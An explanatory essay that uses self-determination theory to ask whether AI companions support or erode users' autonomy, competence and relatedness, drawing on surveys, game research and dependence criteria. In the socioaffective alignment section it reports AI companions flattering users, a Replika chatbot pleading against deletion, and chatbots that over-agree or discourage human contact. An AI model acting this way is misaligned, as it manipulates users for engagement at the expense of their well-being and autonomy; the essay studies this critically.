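# Measuring whether AI companions support or erode autonomy, competence and relatedness

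## What are AI companions, and which psychological needs are at stake?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some people treat one as a friend or partner, while others talk over a bad day with the same assistant that drafts their emails. Researchers disagree about the long-term effects. Some report that users feel less lonely and better understood, while others worry that users come to depend on the AI and let their other relationships and skills lapse. Self-determination theory (SDT), which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from work they began in the 1970s, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. Researchers can use it to state the disagreement more precisely, by asking whether a companion leaves its user better or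 worse off on each of these needs.

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who use AI in this way. On an ordinary evening, one participant, P18, curls up on the couch with the TV on and chats with an AI while their husband programs upstairs. P18's father, the one person who had really understood them, had died, and P18 said of the AI, "it just gets me". The AI also helps between medical appointments by tracking P18's moods, and it usually notices things P18 has missed.

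That could be a good arrangement. P18 is grieving, has found some comfort and keeps a closer eye on their health, at an hour when their husband is busy anyway. It could also be the start of a gradual decline, in which the couple stop spending evenings together and P18 stops noticing their own symptoms. To tell which, one would need to know what P18 did with those evenings before, whether the couple now talk less than they otherwise would, whether P18 could still catch a warning sign with the AI switched off, and whether P18 could skip a night without a struggle. Hardest of all, one would need some idea of how P18 would be doing if they had never used the AI. Interviews cannot show that, and Eom and Renner say explicitly that theirs do not.

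### Dedicated apps and general assistants

People use two kinds of AI product as companions. *Me Myself and AI* (2025), from the research organisation Autonomy, treats apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as a separate category. Their makers design them to simulate a continuing relationship, often with a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and long-term memory. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not presented as companions, but users can treat them that way. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

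The definition of an AI companion has to rest on how people use a product rather than on the product itself. Eom and Renner likewise define companionship as a sustained, emotionally significant engagement with a conversational agent, on any platform. One person may use a chatbot for help with spreadsheets while another confides in the same chatbot. By this definition, someone who tries a single role-play on Character.AI and never returns does not have a companion.

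Researchers often call these bonds parasocial, a term for the lasting, one-sided attachment people form to a media figure or character who does not know them. Eom and Renner think the term fits badly because a television character never answers the individual viewer, whereas an AI replies to what its user types and can build up a history with that user.

### How many people use them

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,028 UK adults, who then entered a trial of warmer and cooler chatbots. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race. In the year before the survey, 33% had turned to AI for emotional support, company or social contact; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

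Kirk and colleagues also report that 5% used an AI designed for companionship and 68% a general-purpose one. These are percentages of the participants who reported some companionship use, who could select several products, according to a chart note in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. If that group is close to the 33% who had used AI this way, dedicated products reach a little under 2% of British adults and general assistants about 22%.

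Even the 33% is a loose upper bound for companions as defined here, because it counts someone who had a single conversation with ChatGPT about a break-up eleven months ago. At most 12% had the weekly or daily habit that an ongoing relationship suggests. The participants had also signed up for a study of talking to AI, so they may have been more willing than most people to do so, and the figures are now well over a year old.

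Newer surveys use different questions, so they do not show a trend. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, at Elon University in North Carolina, counts 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes. The most common purpose by far was entertainment (66% of the group). Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely. ChatGPT dominates in this group too. In the past six months, 83% had used it, compared with 8% for Character.AI, though that question covered use for any purpose.

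AI companionship looks more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Gallup's researchers say their data cannot establish whether the AI supplements or replaces human relationships.

Most companion use seems to happen on general assistants, so findings about devoted Replika users may not apply well to the much larger group who occasionally confide in ChatGPT.

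### The three needs

Deci and Ryan define the needs more narrowly than everyday speech does. Autonomy means acting from choices one endorses as one's own. Competence means being and feeling effective in what one does. Relatedness means caring for others and being cared for by them. SDT also distinguishes between a need that goes unmet, as when nothing in a person's week happens to satisfy it, and need frustration, when something actively works against the need.

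| Need | Satisfied | Merely unmet | Actively frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Ana takes an evening class because the subject interests her | Ana's evenings follow a routine she has never thought much about | Ana's partner pressures her until she drops the class |
| Competence | Ben cooks a difficult dish and it comes out well | Ben lives on toast and never tries anything harder | Ben's flatmate keeps taking the pan from him and saying he will burn it |
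| Relatedness | Cleo's friend rings after a bad day, and Cleo does the same for her | Cleo has just moved to a new town and knows nobody well | Cleo's colleagues mock her and leave her out |

Someone can score low on satisfaction without any frustration, so researchers need to ask about both. SDT links satisfaction mainly to growth and well-being, and frustration more closely to distress. A chatbot that offers little doesn't change the user's relatedness, but one that criticizes the user's friends undermines it. Among the American companion users, 6% said their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people. That share is small and based on the users' own impressions, but such discouragement suggests frustration, whereas a complaint about dull conversation would suggest only low satisfaction.

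Autonomy is the need that people most often misread, because it sounds like independence, which means not relying on others. A person can rely heavily on someone and still act autonomously if, on reflection, they endorse doing so. Eom and Renner's participant P10 used Claude to get through a period of acute stress, called it a coping tool and planned to stop once the need had passed. This reliance appears to have been chosen. By contrast, someone might run every message to their partner past an AI because sending one unchecked has become unbearable. Nobody is forcing them, but they feel pressure from within and may well wish they could stop. A person can also be independent without being very autonomous, like a man who refuses all help because he would feel ashamed to ask. So when 53% of American companion users say they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, the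 figure measures how many rely on AI this way but not whether they do so autonomously.

People can feel more competent without becoming more competent. After using AI, 73% of the same American group often or sometimes felt confident, but 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and an AI that approves of everything can create this false sense of competence. P14, another of Eom and Renner's interviewees, had become more confident and keener for social contact since opening up to an AI, but could not say whether this came from working through problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". More encouragingly, P7 used a therapeutic chat daily for six months to analyse social interactions, then deleted it on realising they could manage alone. But this is P7's own judgement. To find out whether P7 reads people better, someone would have to test it or ask the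 people P7 deals with.

In SDT, the need for relatedness includes being someone others can turn to, as well as receiving care. Most discussion of AI companionship is about what the user receives, such as attention, patience and a sense of being understood. One respondent to the American survey wrote that "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships" and that an AI gains no self-worth from how its user feels about it. Some users do feel they are looking after something. P4 compared a companion to a little zoo inside the computer that they like to check up on. It is disputed whether such care can benefit the AI, but it would benefit a sister or a neighbour, and a person who gives their care to an AI may have less left for other people. A companion could therefore satisfy the need to receive care inside the app while the need to give it is increasingly unmet elsewhere.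 This is one reason SDT researchers distinguish "spheres of experience", the levels at which technology can affect a need, from a product's interface up to a person's whole life.

### Loneliness, isolation and relatedness

Few studies of companions measure relatedness. Most measure loneliness, some measure isolation, and reports of the results often slide from one to another.

Social isolation depends on how many people a person sees and how often. Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants. P12, who is recently divorced, is lonely but not isolated. They deal with more than a hundred people a day at work but still miss talking with someone who knows them well. A person with two good friends who wants no more than that may be fairly isolated but not lonely at all. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness with the UCLA-8 scale and social ties with the Lubben-6 scale.

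Loneliness is the gap between the connection a person wants and the connection they have, so it can shrink because they find more connection or because they want less. If an AI led a man to stop missing his friends, his loneliness score would improve while his isolation got worse, and this would look like a success in a study that used only a loneliness scale. Relatedness is different because it depends on mutual care. A fall in loneliness is decent evidence that someone feels better, but it is only a proxy for relatedness, and a weaker one when the new connection is with software.

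### Reading an effect size

To compare results from questionnaires with different scales, researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference in scores by the SD, which measures how much scores typically vary between people.

Suppose a loneliness scale runs from 8 to 32, and people typically differ from the average by about 5 points, the standard deviation (SD). After a month, a group with a companion averages 17 and a comparison group averages 18. The effect is one point divided by five, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the companion group is now less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.05 SD would be a quarter of a point, and the percentage would be 52%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

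The SD depends on who is in the study. If the researchers had recruited only very lonely people, whose scores might have an SD of just 2.5 points, the same one-point change would equal 0.4 SD. An average can also hide opposite effects. If half the users became three points less lonely and the other half three points more, the reported effect would be zero.

### Objections to SDT as a yardstick

Critics have long doubted that the three needs are universal. Autonomy in particular can look like a Western preference for self-direction, of little use for judging people who put family duty first. Deci and Ryan reply that this confuses autonomy with independence. A daughter who enters the profession her parents chose acts autonomously if she shares their reasons, but not if she does so out of fear. They add that a need affects people whether or not they say they value it, much as a vitamin deficiency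 can harm people who have never heard of the vitamin. This reply answers the charge of individualism fairly well, but it makes the claim of universality hard to refute, because a defender of the theory can describe almost any duty that turns out well as one the person had "really" endorsed.

The reliance on self-report seems a more serious problem for this subject. SDT researchers mostly ask people how free, capable and connected they feel. They defend this by arguing that needs are experiences, and that people are the best judges of their own experiences. They also have some behavioural measures. In his early experiments, Deci recorded how long people kept working on a puzzle once they were free to stop. The defence has some force for autonomy and relatedness, but it is weaker for competence, because a flattering AI could directly raise people's ratings of how capable they feel. Ratings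 also depend on people's expectations. Among the young people in Gallup's survey who had AI friends, almost half of the Australians but only 12% of the Poles rated the relationship as high quality. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the companions differed or people's standards did.

Other critics reject psychological needs as the measure of well-being. Hedonists define well-being as the balance of pleasure over pain, so if P18 enjoys the evenings, that mostly settles whether they are good for P18. Desire theorists define it as getting what one wants. By that standard, it matters that 24% of American companion users say they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". Deci and Ryan answer that people can enjoy and want things that leave them worse off, and that the needs help to explain why. Some psychologists accept the needs approach but would add security, meaning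 or self-esteem. Deci and Ryan count something as a need only if going without it harms people in general, and they tend to treat self-esteem as a result of meeting the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

Their replies leave one version of this last complaint unanswered. If relatedness requires mutual care and an AI cannot care, then by definition a companion cannot satisfy the need, regardless of the data. The sensible precaution is to measure not only the bond with the AI but also the user's relationships with other people, which a companion could help or harm, and to report mood and loneliness alongside the needs. If a companion leaves someone more cheerful but less connected to the people around them, the measurements may all be correct, and the remaining disagreement is about whether mood or connection matters more.

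## Can a companion satisfy a need in the app and frustrate it in the rest of life?

SDT researchers who study technology expect such mixed results. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) sets out the spheres of experience in a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). A product can satisfy a need in one sphere while frustrating it in another, so a single score for autonomy or relatedness may hide a conflict.

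Peters and colleagues distinguish six spheres. Adoption runs from first hearing about a product to first using it. The interface is direct contact with the product, through its buttons, menus and display. Tasks are what the product lets people do, such as tracking a symptom, and behaviour is the wider activity those tasks serve, such as managing asthma. Life is the rest of a user's life, including the hours when the product is off. Society contains the other five spheres and includes people who never use the product.

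Good results in one sphere may not extend to others. Peters and colleagues point out that somebody can become very skilled with calendar software and then feel overwhelmed when it shows all their commitments in colour on one screen. An excellent egg timer may make its owner a more capable cook without changing how satisfied they are with life.

### One feature across the spheres

Suppose Dan starts using a companion app after his sister, the person he talks to most, moves abroad. The app is available day and night and replies within seconds. The table shows how that constant availability could affect him in each sphere.

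| Sphere | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Dan wants someone to think aloud with after late shifts | Dan feels he mustn't bother anyone, so an app seems the only option |
| Interface | He decides when to start and stop talking | The app messages him first, and he feels he has to answer |
| Task | He rehearses a difficult call to his sister until he knows what he wants to say | He no longer trusts himself to word a text to her unaided |
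| Behaviour (staying close to his sister) | He makes the call and it goes well | Rehearsing calms him so much that he never makes the call |
| Life | He sleeps better and has more patience with his friends | Late nights with the app crowd out football, and he feels less in charge of his time |
| Society | His sister hears from a calmer brother | His sister, who has never used the app, hears from him less |

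If the rehearsal makes Dan feel capable but removes his reason to call, his competence goes up in the task sphere while his relatedness goes down in the behaviour sphere.

The result depends heavily on which behaviour the researcher picks. Peters and colleagues treat games as an exception because a game doesn't serve a separate activity, and a companion might be another. Dan's app will pass almost automatically if the researcher defines the behaviour as "having someone to talk to", but could easily fail if it is "staying close to his sister".

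Peters and colleagues also call the three needs safe targets for designers, arguing that nobody can feel too autonomous, competent or connected. For companions, this seems true only of a person's life as a whole. In their own account of overuse, a casual game can be so satisfying that it crowds out a player's friends and other things the player values, which reduces relatedness and autonomy in the life sphere. They conclude that anyone who claims a technology improves well-being, or merely does no harm, has to measure its effects in that sphere.

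A companion can also frustrate a need in the app while helping the user in the rest of life. *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* (Janssen and Schadenberg, 2024) applies METUX to robots that people may treat as partners in a relationship. It describes a robot that helps people reach their goals but reduces their autonomy in the process by prescribing strict rules. A companion that nagged Dan to ring his sister every Sunday might do the same.

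A feature can have opposite effects even within one sphere. In *The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement*, Park (2026) studied AI-generated personalities on Instagram and concluded that their constant presence can meet followers' needs, but that followers can feel the same needs are frustrated when they see the relationship as a commercial production. Park analysed posts and comments and didn't use a need questionnaire, so the study shows how the conflict might arise but not how common it is.

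### Questionnaires for each sphere

Peters and colleagues drafted questionnaires for the model. One covers adoption, and the TENS scales (Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction) cover the interface, tasks and life. For behaviour, they suggested adapting existing scales, such as one about exercise. In TENS-Life, people rate how far they agree with statements like "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should", and agreement with that statement is meant to indicate frustrated autonomy.

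The original scales did not separate satisfaction from frustration. In 2023 a team from Cambridge, Imperial College London and other universities published revised versions that do, including one for behaviour, after two studies with 1,521 participants. In the larger study, participants scored statements about Facebook, TikTok or a learning platform (Blackboard or Moodle) from 1 to 7. The final scales have three statements for the satisfaction of each need and three for its frustration, so TENS-Life has 18.

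In the life sphere, Facebook and TikTok scored higher than the learning platforms for relatedness, and the learning platforms scored higher for competence, as one would expect. All four products satisfied autonomy and competence far more in the behaviour sphere than in the life sphere.

A minority of users showed the combination that METUX predicts, in which a need is satisfied in the interface but frustrated in life. For autonomy, 9% of TikTok users and 5% of Facebook users scored above the midpoint on both measures. For competence, 7% of TikTok users and 10% of Facebook users did.

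The conflict over autonomy also appeared in 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users, though few people use Moodle compulsively. Students usually have to use these platforms, which may explain some of the frustration they reported. Careless answers may explain some of it too. The gap between TikTok and the learning platforms was only four to six percentage points, and the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

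A company that tracks only how much users like its companion could miss frustrated needs in the rest of their lives. When the team analysed all the spheres together, people with more life-level frustration were less satisfied with TikTok, but Facebook showed no such link. For the learning platforms, only need satisfaction in the interface predicted how satisfied people were overall.

Anyone who uses the scales for companions will have to change them. The interface version leaves out relatedness because the team reasoned that buttons and menus cannot make people feel connected to others. But users converse with a companion through its interface, and much of the feeling of connection arises there. New questions would have to measure closeness to the AI separately from closeness to people.

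An AI grader cannot fill in TENS-Life for a user. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), researchers had AI advisers talk to simulated people seeking help, and another AI model scored the conversations with TENS-Life. Mistral-Medium got the lowest scores for support and the highest for frustration on all three needs. These scores could be useful for comparing how the advisers behave in conversation, but they don't measure how the advice affects the rest of a person's life, because the people seeking help were simulated.

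### Addition, compensation or displacement

Suppose the app does satisfy Dan's need for relatedness while he uses it. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) states three hypotheses about how satisfaction in video games relates to the rest of life, and they apply fairly easily to companions.

Under the addition hypothesis, satisfaction in the app adds to satisfaction in life. Dan's life-level relatedness might rise from 4 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale while he sees as much of other people as before. Under compensation, his score drops from 5 to 3 when his sister leaves, and he turns to the app because of that loss. The score may then recover a little or stay at 3. Under displacement, his score is 5 when he starts using the app and falls to 4 because he stops ringing people.

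Researchers cannot distinguish compensation from displacement with a one-off survey, because both produce heavy users with low scores. They need to know whether a person's score fell before or after they started using the app. Compensation would explain why the person started, but not whether the app helped. The same person may also go through both, first using the app to get over a loss and then letting it crowd out their remaining friends.

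The effect of displacement also depends on what the app replaces. Ballou, Hakman and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Video Games Affect Mental Health?*, note that a study of one extra hour of gaming may lump together an hour taken from childcare and an hour taken from Netflix. An hour with a companion might replace dinner with a friend, or it might replace scrolling alone in bed. Researchers can learn little about displacement from average hours of use unless they also find out what those hours replaced.

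Some research on AI itself suggests that people use companions to compensate for needs unmet elsewhere. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) uses SDT to interpret why people seek comfort from AI, and suggests that they may turn to it for companionship when their relationships are limited, fragile or hard to reach. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes companions as competing with other people and institutions at particular moments. It also reports that for some users the rewards faded once the conversations had served their purpose, so compensation need not become a lasting habit.

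The evidence that satisfying a need in an app adds to its satisfaction in general comes mainly from games. University XP's *The Basic Needs in Games (BANG) model* (2025) reprints the abstract of Nick Ballou's doctoral thesis, for which he collected 2,000 responses from 400 players. When players felt more need satisfaction than usual in their games, they also reported more than usual in general. Comparing players with themselves rules out the explanation that contented people enjoy everything more, but a good week could still improve both the games and the rest of life. Playing time had no meaningful relationship with later mental health.

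### What video games suggest about compensation

Long before companion apps became popular, SDT researchers were studying why people play video games and why some can't stop. *A Motivational Model of Video Game Engagement* (Przybylski, Rigby and Ryan, 2010) belongs to a line of research that explains the appeal of games by how well they satisfy the three needs. In 2011, Rigby and Ryan proposed the "need density" hypothesis, which holds that problem gaming is most likely when a person's needs are well satisfied in games and frustrated elsewhere. Games are attractive in that situation because the satisfaction they offer is immediate, consistent and dense (a lot of it comes in a short time).

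That description fits companions at least as well. A friend may take a day to reply and then be distracted, whereas Dan's app answers in seconds and gives him its full attention. A blogger who fell in love with an AI character wrote that "It will never ghost you or reply slower". If Dan's friends start to seem slow by comparison, he may make less effort with them. His needs would then be less satisfied outside the app, and he would have more reason to open it.

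In *Exploring the pull and push underlying problem video game use* (2018), Mills, Milyavskaya and colleagues surveyed 922 adults to test how satisfaction in games and frustration in daily life combine. Problem gaming was highest among people who were high in both. Among players whose frustration was one standard deviation (SD) above average, each additional SD of in-game satisfaction went with 0.37 SD more problem gaming. Among those one SD below average, it went with 0.25 SD more. The combination therefore matters only modestly, because satisfying games went with more problem gaming even among people with little frustration. This is closer to a view that *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* attributes to Bender and Gentile, in which satisfaction in games is a risk factor and satisfaction in real life is a protective factor, and the two are somewhat independent.

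In *A cross-sectional study on gaming intensity and social vulnerability in adolescents*, researchers expected young people with chronic illnesses to have more trouble with their peers and therefore to play more. But those with chronic illnesses had no more trouble than other adolescents and played about as much, so the comparison can't show whether trouble with peers leads to more gaming.

In *Having to versus wanting to play*, Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues (2009) predicted that high need satisfaction would lead to "harmonious passion", in which people feel they want to play, and low need satisfaction to "obsessive passion", in which they feel they have to. But when Obst, Mandryk and colleagues surveyed 170 players, they found that need satisfaction from games predicted both kinds of passion. If the same is true of companions, we can't tell from a high in-app score whether Dan opens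 the app because he wants to or because he feels he has to.

Play logs give less support to the theory that people play to compensate for frustrated needs. In their 2026 study, Ballou and colleagues combined daily questionnaires from 555 American players with logs of what they played over 30 days. If the theory is right, people should be more likely to play in the 24 hours after reporting frustration in their lives. Across the analyses, need experiences had weak or no links with short-term playing. People may turn to a companion more readily than to a game after a bad day, and a month may be too short to detect a habit that builds slowly. Still, researchers should check usage logs before relying on the claim that people use companions because their needs are frustrated.

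Their questionnaire also shows a problem with borrowing measures from games. Its relatedness item for gaming reads "I felt I formed relationships with other players and/or characters." A friendship with a human teammate and an attachment to a fictional villager can therefore earn the same score, although the difference between human and artificial relationships is what's at issue with companions.

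In an early study of AI use, *How Do Personal Attributes Shape AI Dependency in Chinese Higher Education Context?*, Zhong, Luo and Lyu (2024) surveyed 958 Chinese university students about need frustration in their lives and dependency on ChatGPT for academic work. With the other factors in the model held constant, students whose frustration was one SD higher scored 0.14 SD higher on dependency. More frustrated students also expected more from ChatGPT, and those who expected more were more dependent, which adds an indirect link of about 0.08 SD.

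These associations are small, come from a single survey, and could run in either direction. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT may feel less competent as a result. The students were also using ChatGPT for coursework, so the survey doesn't provide direct evidence about companionship, though it gives researchers a reason to test compensation among companion users.

### Socioaffective alignment and its three dilemmas

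A companion could also change what its user wants. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this undermines a common way of thinking about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers typically specify a person's goals and use that person's feedback to judge whether the system meets them, which assumes that the system influences neither the goals nor the feedback. But a year of nightly conversations with a companion may change what Dan wants from his evenings and lead him to judge the companion more kindly.

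Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. They worry about "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and a Replika chatbot trying to talk its user out of deleting the app. A system trained to win approval can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

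They set out three dilemmas, one for each need. For competence, Dan's present interests conflict with his future ones. A companion that drafts every awkward message spares him some discomfort tonight, but one that makes him try first may leave him more capable next year. For autonomy, it is hard to tell Dan's own choices from those the AI brought about when he shares his thoughts with it daily and trusts its advice. For relatedness, they ask how to weigh the comfort of an AI bond against human relationships, since a companion that never disagrees could leave him less able to handle disagreement from people.

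The paper makes a conceptual argument and offers no new data on how often companions do these things. But its central point doesn't depend on how often they do. If a companion can influence the standards people judge it by, their approval is weaker evidence that it is good for them.

One objection is that this is paternalistic. Dan is an adult and says the app makes him feel connected, and SDT researchers normally take such reports seriously. Friends and partners also change what people want, and hardly anyone thinks an expert should supervise those relationships. The objection is a particular problem for SDT, which counts autonomy as a need, because an app that withholds help for Dan's own good could frustrate his autonomy.

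Kirk and colleagues partly meet it. They write that an AI might use evidence and argument to help someone change a habit "if this is sought by the user", and they want tools that help people notice dynamics they "would not reflectively endorse". Both proposals make the user's considered view the standard. But they also suggest "friction by design", deliberate obstacles that steer people away from AI help so that their skills don't decline, and they don't say that the user must ask for these. Such an obstacle is harder to defend if the company imposes it on Dan than if he switches it on himself.

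Helping a user cut down often doesn't require overruling what he says. If Dan likes the app but agrees that he spends more time on it than he should, he is reporting both satisfaction in the app and frustration in the rest of his life, and helping him cut down respects his wishes. The objection to overruling him is much stronger if he is happy with the app and with his life but sees his friends half as often. SDT researchers may say his relatedness is suffering whether or not he minds, and they could be right. Kirk and colleagues would add that the app may have shaped his contentment, though they concede that it is hard to tell undue influence from a legitimate change of preference. In that case it seems reasonable to tell Dan what has changed and to ban tricks such as pleading with him not to leave, but not to limit his use of an app he is content with.

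### Reading the two levels together

The table below sorts users by how a need has changed in the app and in the rest of life. Both changes should be measured against how the person would have fared without the companion or with an earlier version of it. For relatedness, the life columns refer to relationships with other people.

| | Need better met in life | Need less well met in life |
|---|---|---|
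| **Need better met in the app** | The companion adds to life or makes up for something missing. Dan enjoys the app and rings his sister more often. | The companion probably displaces something better. Dan feels understood every night and is losing touch with his friends. |
| **Need less well met in the app** | The companion is less pleasant but more useful, or has done its job. Dan finds its reminders to ring people annoying, but he rings them. | The companion fails at both levels. An update makes it colder, and Dan spends his evenings trying to get the old one back instead of seeing anyone. |

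## When does a bond with an AI count as dependence?

If Dan spends his evenings trying to undo an update to his companion app, he may be dependent on it. He may also just be sad about losing something he was fond of, as people were about television characters long before AI companions existed.

### Bonds with people on a screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in a 1956 essay subtitled "Observations on Intimacy at a Distance". According to AURA Lab's reference entry *parasocial interaction*, they based the idea on watching how radio and television hosts came across to their audiences, and they ran no experiments. The entry gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on days off and may grieve when the anchor retires.

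If people used bonds with television figures to replace friends, we would expect the loneliest viewers to have the strongest bonds. In *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) surveyed viewers and found no significant link between loneliness and the strength of the bond with a local newscaster. Such bonds can still comfort people. In *Social Surrogacy* (2009), Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg reminded people of trouble in a close relationship, which normally lowers mood and self-esteem, and found that thinking about a favourite programme protected them against the drop. Neither study tracked whether viewers saw less of their friends over time, so they are only weak evidence that these bonds supplement human ones.

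Researchers have also studied how people react when a bond with a television character ends. Cohen (2004), in *Parasocial Break-Up from Favorite Television Characters*, asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite character went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do after a real relationship ends. People with more intense bonds expected to be more upset, as did people who tend to worry about rejection in their own relationships. Eyal and Cohen (2006), in *When Good Friends Say Goodbye*, surveyed 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. The intensity of a student's bond with a favourite character was the best predictor of distress, and lonelier students were also more distressed.

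Nobody concluded that these students were dependent on *Friends*. Their distress was evidence that they cared about the characters, but it did not show whether they could have stopped watching.

### What changes when the character answers

*Friends* could keep a fan company, but she still had to ask a real person for advice about her sister. An AI that answers, remembers and adapts to its user can do some of what friends do. The mildly reassuring findings about newscasters therefore provide little evidence about whether AI companions displace people.

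The findings about endings probably apply better to AI companions, because people can grieve for a character who never replied to them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes several studies in which Replika users grieved after an update or a technical fault changed their companion.

*Friends* also aired for only half an hour a week, and its characters couldn't ask viewers to stay when an episode ended. An AI companion can keep talking indefinitely, and some apps do ask users to stay. Users have to decide when to stop, so control over use matters far more with a companion than it did with a sitcom.

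### Four terms and their criteria

Researchers often define attachment and addiction to AI in overlapping ways. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defined generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems combined with difficulty stopping. Including attachment in the definition makes it hard to find out whether attached users are more likely to become addicted.

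The table keeps the terms apart.

| Term | What has to be present | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The person regularly leaves a task, a decision or the work of calming down to the AI | Liking the AI or trusting its answers |
| Attachment | The person stays close to a particular AI, turns to it when upset, draws confidence from it for the rest of life, and is distressed by separation | Fondness, daily use or a feeling that the AI is human-like |
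| Dependence | The person finds use hard to control or give up, and continues despite harm or lost alternatives | Long hours, or distress when the AI is unavailable |
| Behavioural addiction | Loss of control lasts, seriously impairs the person's life and has no better explanation | A few intense weeks, or a habit the person has chosen and could drop |

The criteria for attachment come from research on infants and their carers, which psychologists later extended to adults. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists the same four functions and stresses that liking something or using it often doesn't amount to attachment. Two of the functions, safe haven and secure base, are easy to confuse. If Dan opens the app after a row at work and feels calmer, the app is a safe haven. If he dares to have a difficult conversation with his boss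 because he knows he can talk it over with the app afterwards, it is a secure base. The secure base matters more for the three needs because it should leave him freer and more capable outside the app. A companion that offers only a safe haven could become a way to avoid difficult situations.

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* has a somewhat looser criterion for dependence than the table, since it accepts either impaired control or functional harm. It seems better to require both. Someone who knowingly gives up an hour's sleep for a conversation they enjoy may be making a bad choice, but it is still their choice. A person who can't resist opening the app twice a day has a habit if it does no harm. Neither person's autonomy is frustrated in the way it is for someone who wants to stop, has reason to and still can't.

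The criteria for behavioural addiction are stricter still. *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther et al., 2017) requires significant harm or distress that persists and impairs functioning. It excludes cases that another disorder explains better and cases in which the behaviour is a way of coping. The coping exclusion would rule out many companion users, who often start because they are lonely or unhappy. It is also debatable, since many people gamble to escape their troubles and can still become addicted.

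### Four hard cases

Maya talks to an AI companion for three hours a day. She also has a partner, plays in a band and sees friends most weekends. She relies on the AI and may be attached to it, but nothing so far suggests dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in managing emotions. Maya's social life doesn't rule out dependence, though, because her use could be harming her sleep or her job. A researcher would want to know whether she has ever tried to cut down, and what happened.

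Tom uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day and panics whenever it goes down. A study that defined dependence by hours of use would miss him, yet he may be closer to dependence than Maya. That depends on what he uses the chatbot for. If he needs it to finish a report by noon, his panic is about the deadline. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse this functional dependence with emotional dependence. If he uses it to get through anxiety before every meeting, the outage shows that he has few other ways to calm down. Even then, panic alone isn't enough to count as dependence. A person with diabetes would panic at losing their insulin, but we wouldn't say they had a problem with insulin. Tom becomes dependent when his use of the chatbot harms him, for example by leading him to avoid meetings, and he can't change it.

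Irene is housebound, has outlived her friends and talks to an AI for most of the day. She would be desolate without it and could hardly give it up, so on a questionnaire she might look like the most dependent of the four. But she had lost her alternatives to illness and bereavement before the AI arrived, so it isn't keeping her from anything better. *Living with a robot at home* describes two residents in Canada whose assistive robot, which let them see other people remotely, was due to leave or had left. One said, "I have a friend and he left." The other expected little to change because he could still ring his family on the bedside phone. Both had access to the same technology, but the second had a familiar substitute. The fairest test for Irene would be to offer her regular visitors. If she welcomed them and talked to the AI less, she had been relying on the best thing available. She would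 be dependent if she began turning visitors away to keep talking to it, and regretted this but couldn't stop.

Sam's companion character has vanished, and he is grieving. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens such reactions to withdrawal, while acknowledging that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. But a replacement should relieve withdrawal more than grief. Someone who craves conversation with an AI ought to feel better with another equally good one, whereas Sam wants that character back. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, a distinction between an understandable response to loss and a lasting inability to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. Sam's sadness in the first weeks shows that he was attached in at least one respect. If he were still missing work a year later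 because he was trying to rebuild the character, he would have a serious problem, though "dependence" would be an odd name for it if he no longer used any AI.

### Has anyone shown attachment or addiction?

A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed 12 original studies for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Dolan reports that they found people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that, by strict criteria, the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team describes a wide spectrum of involvement and rejects a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

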